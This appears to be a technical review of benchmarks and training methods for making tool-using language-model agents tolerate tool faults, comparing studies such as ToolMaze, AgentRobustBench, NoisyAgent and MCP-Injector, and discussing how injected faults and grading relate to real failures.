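Rabanser and colleagues summarize fault tolerance with a single ratio:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

Like a severity curve, the ratio compares performance with and without faults, but at only one fault level. For the booking agent it would be 0.95 at a 10% timeout rate, 0.84 at 20% and 0.63 at 30%, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the fault level.

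In Princeton's results for 15 agents on two benchmarks, fault robustness ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and eight agents scored 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as a ceiling effect and conclude that models handle technical failures well but are more easily disrupted by rewordings of their instructions. However, the test was mild. Nine in ten injected faults were visible errors such as timeouts and refused connections. The injector also made up to three recovery attempts before passing a fault on, so, going by its published pseudocode, agents saw only about 2% of calls fail.

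The three least accurate agents in the study, which completed 16.7%, 27.6% and 27.9% of their tasks, were among the eight with perfect scores. A weak agent has fewer successes to lose, and those successes may come on short, easy tasks where faults have few chances to occur. The ratio is therefore a poor way to choose an agent unless it is reported with accuracy.

The cap at 1 also distorts small differences. Faults rarely help an agent, so a ratio above 1 is usually luck. The cap removes good luck but not bad, which lowers the average score. If chance variation gave the ratio a standard deviation of 0.08, an agent unaffected by faults would score 0.97 on average.

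### Kinds of fault instead of levels

Most recent benchmarks vary the kind of fault but not its severity. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compares nine fault types and finds that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the choice of model. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) compares clean tools with tools that raise exceptions. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reviews several similar benchmarks, including one that injects faults into the connection to the language model itself and reports drops in success of up to 50 points.

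Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give one of the most detailed comparisons in *When Tools Fail*. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and four kinds of fault. Each fault is either explicit, such as an error message, or implicit, such as a negative stock count in an otherwise normal reply. Each is also either transient, so that a retry works, or permanent. ToolMaze injects faults at chosen steps instead of at random, and every model gets the same faulty replies. The table gives success rates for three of the nine models. One of the three appears twice, the second time with a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover.

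| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 69% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 42% | 19% | 3% | 2% |

These drops are much larger than Princeton's, probably mostly because ToolMaze puts faults in a tool the task depends on and includes many that give no error message. The warning raised Gemini's success on transient implicit faults from 7% to 43%, so the agent could recover from many of these faults but did not look for them without the warning.

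A capped ratio can also be misleading. For explicit, transient faults, Qwen3.5-397B would get a perfect 1.00 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get 0.64, although Claude still completed more tasks.

Zhu and colleagues measured recovery separately, as the share of encountered faults that an agent handled correctly. Across six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success without faults, but only 5 points in recovery. At least among these models, gains in ordinary success are therefore a poor guide to gains in handling faults.

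The four kinds of fault do not form a severity scale. Any ranking from least to most harmful would come from the agents' results, so the plot would slope downwards by construction. Success also has a different meaning for some faults. In the tasks with no alternative tools, the agent succeeds by stopping if the fault is permanent, but by finishing the job if there is no fault.

### Gradual and sudden declines

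Few studies from 2026 test the same agent at three or more fault levels, but four give at least a rough curve.

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 382 simulated professional tasks, such as emergency triage and train dispatch. It varied the number of fault events in a task and the number of consecutive calls each event affected. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) used three tool failure rates to test assistants that offer help without being asked. *Gaia2* (2026) used four noise levels that combined tool errors with random events. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared a baseline agent with one whose tool calls went through a protective wrapper, at low, medium and high fault levels.

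| Study | Agent or task | Fault levels | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 to 4 fault events | fell from 71.5% to 60.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 to 4 calls per event | fell from 67.8% to 57.9% |
| *Proactive Agent Research Environment* | Claude | 10%, 20%, 40% of calls | stayed at 40–45% |
| *Proactive Agent Research Environment* | Qwen | 10%, 20%, 40% of calls | stayed at 18–20% |
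| *Proactive Agent Research Environment* | Llama | 10%, 20%, 40% of calls | fell from 20% to 8% |
| *Gaia2* | Claude 4 Sonnet | none, low, medium, high | 31.2%, 35.0%, 23.8%, 8.1% |
| *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* | Baseline, activating a customer | low to high | fell from 92% to 64% |
| *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* | Baseline, invoicing | low, medium, high | 100%, 96%, 96% |

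The decline in OccuBench was gradual. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks both with no faults and with a single fault event. By default, a task had two fault events that each affected two calls. OccuBench varied each setting while keeping the other at its default, so both tests ranged from two affected calls to eight. Success fell by 11.3 points in one test and 9.9 in the other, so the total number of affected calls may matter more than how they are grouped. All these faults were transient, and permanent faults might produce a much steeper curve.

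Claude 4 Sonnet's results on Gaia2 look more like a sudden decline. The small rise at the low noise level is probably chance, and most of the loss came at the two higher levels. But the labels "low", "medium" and "high" don't specify how far apart to plot the levels. If the highest level had several times as many errors as the medium one, the decline per error could have been fairly even. Tool errors and random events also increased together, so the results don't show which caused the decline.

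The customer and invoice tasks show that the same agent can have different curves for different tasks. *Verified Tool Calls* attributes the wrapper's advantage to tasks where repeating an action does harm, such as sending a message twice. With the wrapper, the agent completed the customer task every time at all three levels. For a booking agent, retrying a search is harmless, but retrying confirm_booking after a timeout might buy Bob two seats. A curve that averages over both kinds of call could look gradual even if success on one of them drops sharply.

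Claude's flat curve in the *Proactive Agent Research Environment* covers failure rates only up to 40%. The model agent with three retries per call also looks almost unaffected up to 30%, but it loses about half its success by 60%. A flat curve doesn't show how much further the agent's tolerance extends, so a tester who wants to find the crossing has to keep raising the severity until success falls.

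## Whether training on more varied faults makes tool-using agents more reliable

Training on faults has made several small tool-using models more successful when their tools malfunction. In one experiment, the benefit extended to errors that were not in the model's training. But these experiments mostly varied the kinds of fault or how often they occurred. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an ADR entropy for a tool-using agent, so there is no equivalent of the robot-hand comparison between range width and real performance.

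### Four groups of faults

The closest experiment so far uses AgentRobustBench, which Zhou and colleagues built from 199 single-request tasks with known correct tool calls. The benchmark includes 22 kinds of fault in four groups.

| Group | Kinds of fault | Example | Typical loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | 4 | Typing errors in the user's request | under 5 points |
| Confusing tool lists | 6 | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
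| Misleading descriptions | 6 | A tool whose name suggests it is cheap, although its description lists a higher cost | about 40 points |
| Runtime errors | 6 | A timeout on the first tool call | about 30 points |

The losses are measured from each model's success rate without faults. Most of the 21 models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. Within this range, larger models were not reliably more fault-tolerant. When there were no faults, the 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool completed 77.9% of tasks, compared with 71.4% for the 8-billion version. After runtime errors, the larger version completed 38.3%, compared with 41.8% for the smaller one. Iannillo and colleagues also conclude that scale does not bring fault tolerance.

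To test how a model handles runtime errors, the benchmark returns an error message instead of a result for the model's first tool call, then scores the model's next turn. The model gets full credit if it retries with the correct call and none if it gives up or makes a wrong call.

### Training on sixteen of them

Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomization as a remedy, in a training recipe they call ToolRL-DR. They kept the code and settings of ToolRL, a public recipe that rewards a model for correct tool calls, but replaced its 4,000 ordinary training examples with ones covering the 16 kinds of fault in the first three groups. They held out runtime errors, which ToolRL's fixed examples could not represent anyway, to see whether robustness would transfer to them. A second version of the training set was about half ordinary and half faulty.

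The table compares the resulting models with one trained on ordinary examples and with the starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last four columns give losses in percentage points.

| Training examples | Success without faults | Noisy text | Confusing tool lists | Misleading descriptions | Runtime errors (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
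| Half faulty | 65.8% | 4.9 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| All faulty | 64.3% | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Training only on faulty examples did not hurt performance on fault-free tasks. The model completed 128 of the 199, one more than the model trained on ordinary examples. Its performance also fell 8.4 points less under runtime errors, even though its training examples contained none.

However, the untrained model lost only 23.7 points. Training on ordinary examples made it worse at recovering from runtime errors, and training on faulty examples mostly avoided that decline. After a runtime error, the untrained model succeeded 37.1% of the time, the model trained on ordinary examples 32.3%, and the model trained on faulty examples 41.2%. Training on faulty examples therefore improved on the untrained model by about four points, roughly the same as the gain on tasks without faults.

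The training method mattered more than the faults. A model trained to imitate correct answers in ordinary examples, rather than rewarded for its own attempts, lost 57.7 points under runtime errors.

### A habit of retrying

Pairing each of the 199 tasks with each of the six runtime errors gives 1,194 tests. The model trained on ordinary examples failed 808 of them, and the one trained on faulty examples failed 702. Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures into abandoned calls, where the model wrote text but made no further tool call, and wrong calls.

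| Training examples | Successes | Abandoned calls | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 386 | 380 (47.0% of failures) | 428 |
| All faulty | 492 | 240 (34.2% of failures) | 462 |

Abandoned calls fell by 140, while successes rose by 106 and wrong calls by 34. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model retrying more persistently, and the counts fit that explanation. In one of their examples, a bank balance lookup timed out and the model trained on ordinary data asked the customer to supply the account token again, when repeating the lookup would have earned full credit. It is less clear why practice with typing errors and badly labelled tools should teach persistence.

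The scoring also rewards a retry after every kind of error, including errors that a retry would not normally fix.

| Runtime error | Untrained | Ordinary examples | All faulty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Rejected credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unreadable reply | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
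| Reply with missing or extra fields | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

Rate limits and rejected credentials accounted for 43% of the improvement over ordinary training. If a booking agent's login has expired, retrying the call immediately will usually produce the same error, and the agent would do better to tell the customer. AgentRobustBench would score that response zero. Some of the measured gain would therefore probably disappear in real use.

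### More faults and more kinds of fault

Zhou and colleagues describe a dose response, in which models trained on more faulty examples lose less success when tested with faults. Their results support this only for misleading descriptions, where the loss falls from 45.0 points to 36.4 and then 33.1. Nearly half of the drop from 36.4 to 33.1 comes from the higher success without faults of the model trained on half faulty examples. When tested with misleading descriptions, the two models differed by 12 cases out of 696.

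For runtime errors, the losses of 23.2 and 23.1 points are practically the same, and the half-faulty model succeeded slightly more often (42.6% versus 41.2%). The researchers also say that the half-faulty model falls between the other two on noisy text, but its loss of 4.9 points is the largest of the three. Half the examples may be enough to teach whatever transfers, but one training run per mixture can't establish that, and the study's confidence intervals cover only the choice of test tasks. With NVIDIA's robot hand, different random seeds produced very different controllers from the same ranges.

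Another experiment varied the number of fault types in training while keeping the amount of data fixed. One model trained on noisy text and confusing tool lists, and a second trained on those plus misleading descriptions. In tests with misleading descriptions, the first model succeeded 23.0% of the time and the second 30.3%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. Training on other faults therefore raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8), and adding the tested fault raised it by another 7.3. This is good evidence of some transfer, but it doesn't show that variety itself helps, because the second model had trained on the tested fault. Comparing the two models on runtime errors, which neither had seen, would have been more informative.

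Reasoning puzzles provide a cleaner test of variety. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of puzzle, such as sorting numbers or solving a Sudoku, with the same training setup each time. All four models did better on 50 other kinds of puzzle with each increase in the number of kinds used in training. This makes it more plausible that training on many kinds of tool fault would help agents handle unfamiliar ones, although solving puzzles is a different task from dealing with broken tools.

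### One severity and one attempt

ToolRL-DR's training varied the kinds of fault without a scale of severity, so it provides no range width. The main test does not provide a severity curve either, because every runtime error occurs once, on the first tool call.

Zhou and colleagues ran one small test of severity, in which the timeout could recur on retries, up to three times. Success fell from 47.7% with a single timeout to 14.6%. The drop is about what one would expect if the model had the same independent chance of retrying correctly after each timeout, since it would then get through three of them 10.9% of the time. But they ran this test only on the model trained on ordinary examples. Running it on the ToolRL-DR model would have directly tested whether that model had become more persistent.

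The study can't show consistency either. Both ToolRL-DR models attempted each test once, at temperature zero.

### Difficulty that rises during training

Some language-model training raises difficulty automatically, as ADR does. In RLVE, each kind of puzzle starts at level 0, and the highest level goes up by one when the model gets at least 90% of its attempts at that level right. Once the range covers four levels, the lowest level rises too. The width then stays at four however much the model improves, so the useful measure is the highest level reached, rather than the width or its logarithm.

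In RLVE, Zeng and colleagues report that the difficulty levels reached after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12 across 256 kinds of puzzle. Like the units of tool faults, these levels are hard to compare, since level 12 means sorting about nine numbers in one puzzle and finding a path through 15 points in another. Models trained on a fixed range of 0 to 20 did worse than those trained adaptively, even though that range included every level the adaptive training had reached. Similarly, robot controllers that faced the widest ranges from the start learned almost nothing. RLVE shows that developers can report a mastered range for a language model, but it doesn't test whether models that reach higher levels are more reliable.

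*DenoiseRL* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a failed solution to a reasoning problem, and adjusts the difficulty by lengthening or shortening that beginning to keep the model's accuracy near a target. This also trains the model to recover from errors, but the errors are in the reasoning, not in a tool's reply.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyAgent, the nearest equivalent of ADR for tool-using agents, developed for tasks including customer service and travel. The model attempts each task many times, with noise in some attempts and not in others. The noise can be vague or changing requests from a simulated customer, or tools that fail, omit information or return something wrong. Training starts without noise. When the success rate with one type of noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without it, the method makes that noise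 harder and adds it to more attempts, up to half of the total.

This test is much easier to pass than ADR's, because an agent that nearly always fails also has a small gap between its success rates with and without noise. Before training, the smaller of the study's two models completed 1.75% of travel tasks without noise and 0.75% with it, so it would count as having adapted. A high final noise level would therefore be weak evidence of mastery. Chen and colleagues don't report the final level, so it can't be compared with the agent's later success.

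Noisy training improved success. Averaged over six kinds of task, the smaller model completed 25.9% of noisy attempts, compared with 22.1% after the same reinforcement learning without noise. On clean tasks, it scored 29.9% after noisy training and 28.6% after clean training. Noise lowered its average score by 4.5 points before training, 6.6 after clean training and 4.1 after noisy training, much the same pattern as in ToolRL-DR. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the losses were 7.2, 8.5 and 5.6 points, so noisy training made the larger model clearly less sensitive to noise than it was before training.

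The researchers then removed parts of the method and retested the smaller model on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Clean and noisy attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Clean and noisy attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

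Most of the benefit came from mixing noisy attempts with clean ones. Putting noise in every attempt nearly eliminated the benefit of training. Raising the difficulty during training, the part that most resembles ADR, added only 1.5 points under noise. The scores are consistent with 100 tasks attempted four times each. If that is right, the difference is six attempts out of 400, which could easily be luck.

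Noise can also do harm at much lower rates. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter agent trained with tools that failed at random. It tolerated low failure rates, but at 10% its training became less stable and its later performance with working tools dropped clearly. Every failure returned the same message, that the tool was unavailable. The wording of errors may matter, since an agent can learn little from a message without useful detail. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), training a small model to recover from errors raised its accuracy from 17.12% to 17.75% when the error messages were generic, and to 20.38% when simulated messages responded to the particular mistake.

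NoisyAgent's behaviour also complicates the idea that fault training works by encouraging retries. On noisy shopping tasks, the smaller model's tool calls fell from 13.9 to 11.4 per task after noisy training, but it got better at finishing tasks. The trained model completed 23 shopping tasks that the untrained model did not. In 78% of these, the untrained model had collected all the information it needed but never carried out the final action, such as processing a return. This improvement resembles the fall in abandoned calls with ToolRL-DR. Both agents may have learned to keep pursuing the customer's request after an error, which only sometimes requires a retry.

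### Whether fault training makes agents more consistent

No fault-training study appears to have published pass^k. Chen and colleagues ran each test task four times but report only the average success rate and pass@4.

Dividing average success by pass@4 gives the success rate on tasks that the agent completed at least once. For the smaller model under noise, this rate averaged 62% across the six kinds of task after noisy training and 61% after clean training. Noisy training seems to have increased the number of tasks the agent could sometimes complete, without making it much more consistent on them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to noisy training, because the newly completed tasks are probably the hardest and would lower the average.

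On the noisy delivery tasks, the published figures show only that pass^4 is between 0 and 17% after noisy training and between 0 and 12% after clean training. Chen and colleagues could calculate the exact value for each model by counting the tasks that succeeded in all four existing runs.

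## Checking that injected faults resemble real ones

A booking agent can handle every fault its testers inject and still fail on faults that occur in real use. The fault levels in ReliabilityBench are Gupta's own choices. AgentRobustBench takes its fault types from real bug reports but tests each runtime error equally often. Neither benchmark is designed to match how often each fault occurs in real use.

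The earlier retry model assumed that each of a booking's five calls times out independently, so every retry has a fresh chance of working. Suppose instead that the timeouts come from outages that each last for a whole booking. If outages cover 20% of bookings, about 20% of calls still fail, but no retry helps. Success is then 0.95 × (1 − λ) for every agent.

| Retries per call | Success at λ = 20%, independent timeouts | Success at λ = 20%, outages | Mastered range (t = 80%), independent timeouts | Mastered range (t = 80%), outages |
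|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 76% | 0 to 3% | 0 to 16% |
| One | 77% | 76% | 0 to 18% | 0 to 16% |
| Three | 94% | 76% | 0 to 43% | 0 to 16% |

Adding three retries makes the mastered range more than ten times as wide if the test injects independent timeouts, but doesn't change it if the test injects outages. A developer who trained an agent on independent timeouts and deployed it where the faults are outages would get no benefit from the wide range.

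### A fault mix drawn from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a fault injector with a mix of faults based on evidence. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. MCP-Injector sits between the agent and the server, where it can return an error, delay or withhold a reply, or alter what the server sent.

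To choose the mix of faults, the researchers collected threads (bug reports and proposed code changes) from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. Filtering left 57,240 threads, which GPT-4o sorted by type of failure and by whether the failure was permanent, brief or intermittent. About three quarters described no failure. The fault profile comes from the 13,824 threads that gave both the type of failure and its persistence.

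| Type of fault | Share of the profile | Permanent share within the type |
|---|---|---|
| Error message instead of a result | 71.2% | 92% |
| Wrong values in a valid reply | 13.7% | 92% |
| No reply | 8.2% | 85% |
| Reply in an invalid format | 4.0% | 91% |
| Late reply | 1.5% | 75% |
| Small mistake in a valid reply | 1.4% | 92% |

Permanent faults, which retrying cannot fix, make up 91.3% of the profile. The injector also makes them broader than many of the original bugs probably were. It draws a fault at the agent's first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to any tool in that run, so a thread about one broken tool is simulated as a failure of all the tools.

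The experiment used 25 tasks and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, under three conditions (no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with the fault profile), with three random seeds. A language model graded the results of the 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 93% of the faulted runs, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than crashes or time limits.

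Some of those poor answers were reasonable responses to an impossible task. In one run, the agent explained that it could not reach the map search tool and offered to try another approach, but it scored zero on every measure. Almost any agent's score will drop sharply under a profile in which about two runs in three draw a permanent error message if the grader gives no credit for an honest report.

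The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (estimated difference −0.009, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). That interval is very wide, given that the agents kept only about 0.4 of their scores on average, so this comparison could not detect a gain as small as the 5 points per tenfold increase in size that Zhu and colleagues found in recovery. The result is good evidence that a larger model does not solve the problem, but it only weakly supports the claim that size makes no difference.

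### What bug reports leave out

People tend to report faults that they can reproduce, and would rarely open a thread about a timeout that disappeared on the next try. Iannillo and colleagues therefore caution that their fault profile matches the mix of faults in the reports, not how often faults occur, and they treat the profile as a stress test.

This bias could be large. If c is a fault's share of the reports and r is the chance that someone reports it, the fault's share of real incidents is proportional to c / r. The threads contain no information about r. If people are ten times as likely to report a permanent fault as a temporary one, permanent faults make up 51% of real incidents, compared with 91% of the reports. If people are a hundred times as likely, permanent faults make up 9% of real incidents.

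The taxonomy of reported issues in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) is similarly skewed, with 133 issues about how servers define and connect their tools and only one in the category for failing server infrastructure.

Monitoring data suggests that brief faults are more common in practice than in MCP-Injector's profile. The report *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand customers of Datadog's monitoring software. In February 2026, 5% of their calls to language models ended in an error, and 60% of those errors came from rate limits. In March, 2% of calls failed, almost a third of them because of rate limits. Rate limits usually clear after a wait, though these figures cover calls to models, not tools. Brief faults of every type make up only 0.75% of MCP-Injector's profile. In the experiment, brief and intermittent faults together accounted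 for 9 of the 1,905 faults delivered, so the results provide almost no evidence about faults that a retry could fix.

MCP-Injector also omits some types of fault, including truncated replies and replies with missing parts. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools in the ToolUniverse collection, suggests that this omission matters. Many of the failures the audit confirmed arose because a working tool exposed only part of the underlying data, for instance because of limits on fields, filters or pages of results.

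Even the wording of an injected error can be unrealistic. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines 3,001 error messages in 150 popular MCP servers. Among messages about credentials, permissions and rate limits, 128 include advice on what to do next. In 93 of these, the advice, such as running a login command in a terminal, suits a developer but not an agent that has only MCP tools. If the injected error is a plain "access denied", the agent gets no practice at ignoring advice it cannot follow.

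### Faults set and faults received

The tester sets the severity λ. The dose is the number of faults the agent receives, which depends partly on the agent. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs under the fault profile encountered no faults. In 29 of them, the agent never called a tool. In the other 26, the injector drew an intermittent fault that never appeared. Excluding all 55 runs increases the drop in score from 60% to 67%.

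An agent that calls fewer tools can look more robust. One agent converted units from memory instead of calling the conversion tool. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its choice of tools. Converting units from memory is safe, but a booking agent that recalled flight prices from memory would be useless.

The effect also occurs when an agent simply makes fewer tool calls. If each call independently has a probability λ of a fault, a run of n calls has no faults with probability (1 − λ)^n. At λ = 10%, an agent that makes five calls per booking encounters no faults in 59% of bookings, and one that makes three calls encounters none in 73%. If both complete 95% of bookings without a fault and 50% of bookings with one, their overall success rates are 77% and 83%, although they handle faults equally well.

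The shorter run would benefit customers if it did the same job, but not if the agent saved two calls by failing to check the final price. A tester can tell these cases apart only by recording the dose next to the severity and reporting success both over all runs and over the runs that met a fault.

Dropping the runs that met no fault introduces its own bias, because those runs may differ from the rest in other ways. In the MCP-Injector experiment, the matching fault-free runs averaged 7.61 for the runs that met no fault and 8.15 for those that did. The fairest comparison pairs each run that met a fault with a fault-free run of the same task, and on this basis the score fell from 8.15 to 2.72.

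Scores did not fall as the number of faults rose. Among completed runs that met at least one fault, each additional fault was associated with a tiny and uncertain increase of 0.06 points. Iannillo and colleagues attribute this partly to permanent faults, which do their damage on the first call. Agents also kept calling tools when the replies looked valid. Runs with permanently wrong values averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent error messages. Because the number of faults received partly measures how long the agent carried on, it cannot simply replace λ on the horizontal axis of a severity curve.

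### Whether the agent could have caught the fault

An agent can reject a false reply only if something contradicts that reply. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected four silent faults into τ-bench's shopping and airline tasks and recorded when contrary evidence reached the agent. In one fault, the agent tries to change a reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays as it was. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again.

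Agents differed greatly in whether they did so before relying on the change, for example by telling the customer about it.

| Model | Runs | Saw the evidence before relying on the change | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
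| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The agent accepted the false report in 101 of these 141 runs (72%). In 57 of the 101, it never saw contrary evidence, and in another 27 it saw the evidence only after it had first relied on the report. It had the evidence beforehand in only 17. The 72% acceptance rate could therefore make it seem that agents ignore evidence, when most of those that accepted the report had none at the time.

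The test environment also influences whether agents look for contrary evidence. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which they did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which they accepted the false report rose from 76 to all 115. If a pass meant rejecting the report, the agents would pass 34% of the time with the cue and never without it, at the same fault severity. A severity that an agent has mastered in an environment with such cues may be far too hard for it on a website without them. A report of the mastered range should therefore include how often the agent saw contrary evidence in time.

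Another fault moved a return flight to an earlier date that conflicted with the outbound flight listed in the same reply. The agents accepted the wrong date in all 149 runs. Training an agent to look things up twice might fix the reservation problem, but it would not help here, because the agent already had the information it needed.

In 26 of the 27 cases where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end of the run. This often didn't undo the harm, because the customer might already have left for the airport. A test that scores only the agent's last message would count those runs as recoveries.

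### Checking what the agent actually did

When a payment call times out, the agent cannot tell whether the money moved. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe three risky responses. Paying again may charge the customer twice, assuming success may leave the bill unpaid, and issuing a refund may return money that nobody took. After any of these, the agent can still report that it finished the task.

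A task can also go wrong when every call succeeds. In one example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the €1,600 total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid for a trip that is no longer happening.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how often interrupted actions lead to such results. An action is idempotent if sending the same request twice has the same effect as sending it once. A tool can ensure this by giving each action an identifier and ignoring repeats. Xu crashed the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, or delivered the same request to it twice, and counted the effects in the target system. Xu took the requests from 96 recorded model responses and replayed these in every trial, so the experiment tests the software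 around the model, not the model's judgement.

In 200 such trials, three simpler versions of the software each repeated an action 117 times, and the full version never did. Xu then turned off the full version's check of the target system after a crash. The software still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. An agent that avoids duplicates may therefore still lack the information it needs before it can truthfully tell Bob that he has a seat.

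These results matter for range width because ADR widens a range whenever the agent passes the success test. A test that checks only for a confirmed reservation on the cheaper flight in Bob's name would pass a run that bought him two seats. It would reward an agent for retrying confirm_booking until a reply arrived, and ADR would keep widening the timeout range as the agent made more duplicate bookings. τ-bench's comparison of the whole database would detect the extra seat.

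A repeated action can be invisible even in the final state. In one of Xu's operations, the agent's software updates a support ticket. Updating it twice leaves the same contents, and only the target system's action log shows the repeat. The repeat may be harmless here, but it would matter if every update emailed the customer. A thorough test compares the final state with the correct one and counts the actions that produced it.

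Counting successful tool calls is no substitute for measuring task success. In *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email tasks, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls returned a failure, but the share of tasks it passed was much lower than the share of calls that succeeded.

Real tools may also give an agent less help than a test environment does. MCP lets a server label each tool, for instance as safe to repeat, and Trofimov and Novikov examined these labels on 98,291 tools. None of the standard labels lets an agent check whether an earlier action took effect. Individual tools can offer such a check, but the agent has to learn each one separately. An agent that practised on tools with a reliable status check may therefore be unable to use that skill elsewhere.

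### Estimating how often tools fail

Calculating reliability requires q(λ), how often each fault severity occurs in use. Several sources give partial figures. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked the same MCP servers every week for three months. Trofimov and Novikov tried every remote server in the official MCP registry once, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) covers a smaller set of servers from two registries. *BankerToolBench* (2026) counts failed calls in simulated investment-banking work. Pipeworx's *How we cut our MCP gateway's error rate from 28% to 7%* describes a week of calls through the company's service, which connects agents to data sources.

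| Source | What it counts | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,869 servers, checked weekly | 27.3% in week 1, 48.0% in week 12 |
| Trofimov and Novikov | 9,234 servers, checked once | 47.6% |
| *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* | 179 servers | 57.5% |
| *BankerToolBench* | Tool calls in a benchmark | 2.3% to 12%, depending on the model |
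| Pipeworx | 1,579 tool calls in one week | 27.6% |

None of these is an estimate of q(λ). The server checks include abandoned projects that no agent uses, so they probably overstate how often a working agent meets failures. They also don't measure how often a working server fails an individual call. An estimate can go out of date quickly, since the share of working servers in Liu and colleagues' study fell by about 21 percentage points in 12 weeks.

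The figures for calls include both the tools' faults and the agents' mistakes. In BankerToolBench, error rates varied between models using the same tools, with GPT-5.4 the lowest and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Terminal commands, which the model writes itself, failed 11.0% of the time, while file operations failed 0.3% of the time. Pipeworx also found agents choosing the wrong one of several similar tools, though its figure comes from a single company's small sample. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) warns against treating a bad argument from the agent and an unavailable service as one kind of "tool failure". Only an unavailable service belongs in q(λ), because a bad argument is part of the agent's performance and already lowers s(λ). Counting a bad argument in both places would make the agent look less reliable than it is.

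A high error rate may also do little harm. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) finds similar rates of tool errors in the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed and those it failed. The agent usually recovered from the errors and failed for other reasons.

Larger records of real use now exist. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls and their results from coding agents on GitHub, including failed sessions. The paper gives no failure rate, but other researchers could calculate one. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) adds another 2 million calls from coding sessions. Both consist largely of file operations and terminal commands, so they would be a poor guide to flight searches.

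The best source of data on the real faults a booking agent meets is its own log. The developer can remove errors that the agent caused, then calculate the share of calls that failed in each booking. Only first attempts should count towards that share, because an agent that retries ten times during an outage would otherwise add ten extra failures. The retries show how often a failed call later succeeds, and therefore how persistent faults are, which bug reports distort.

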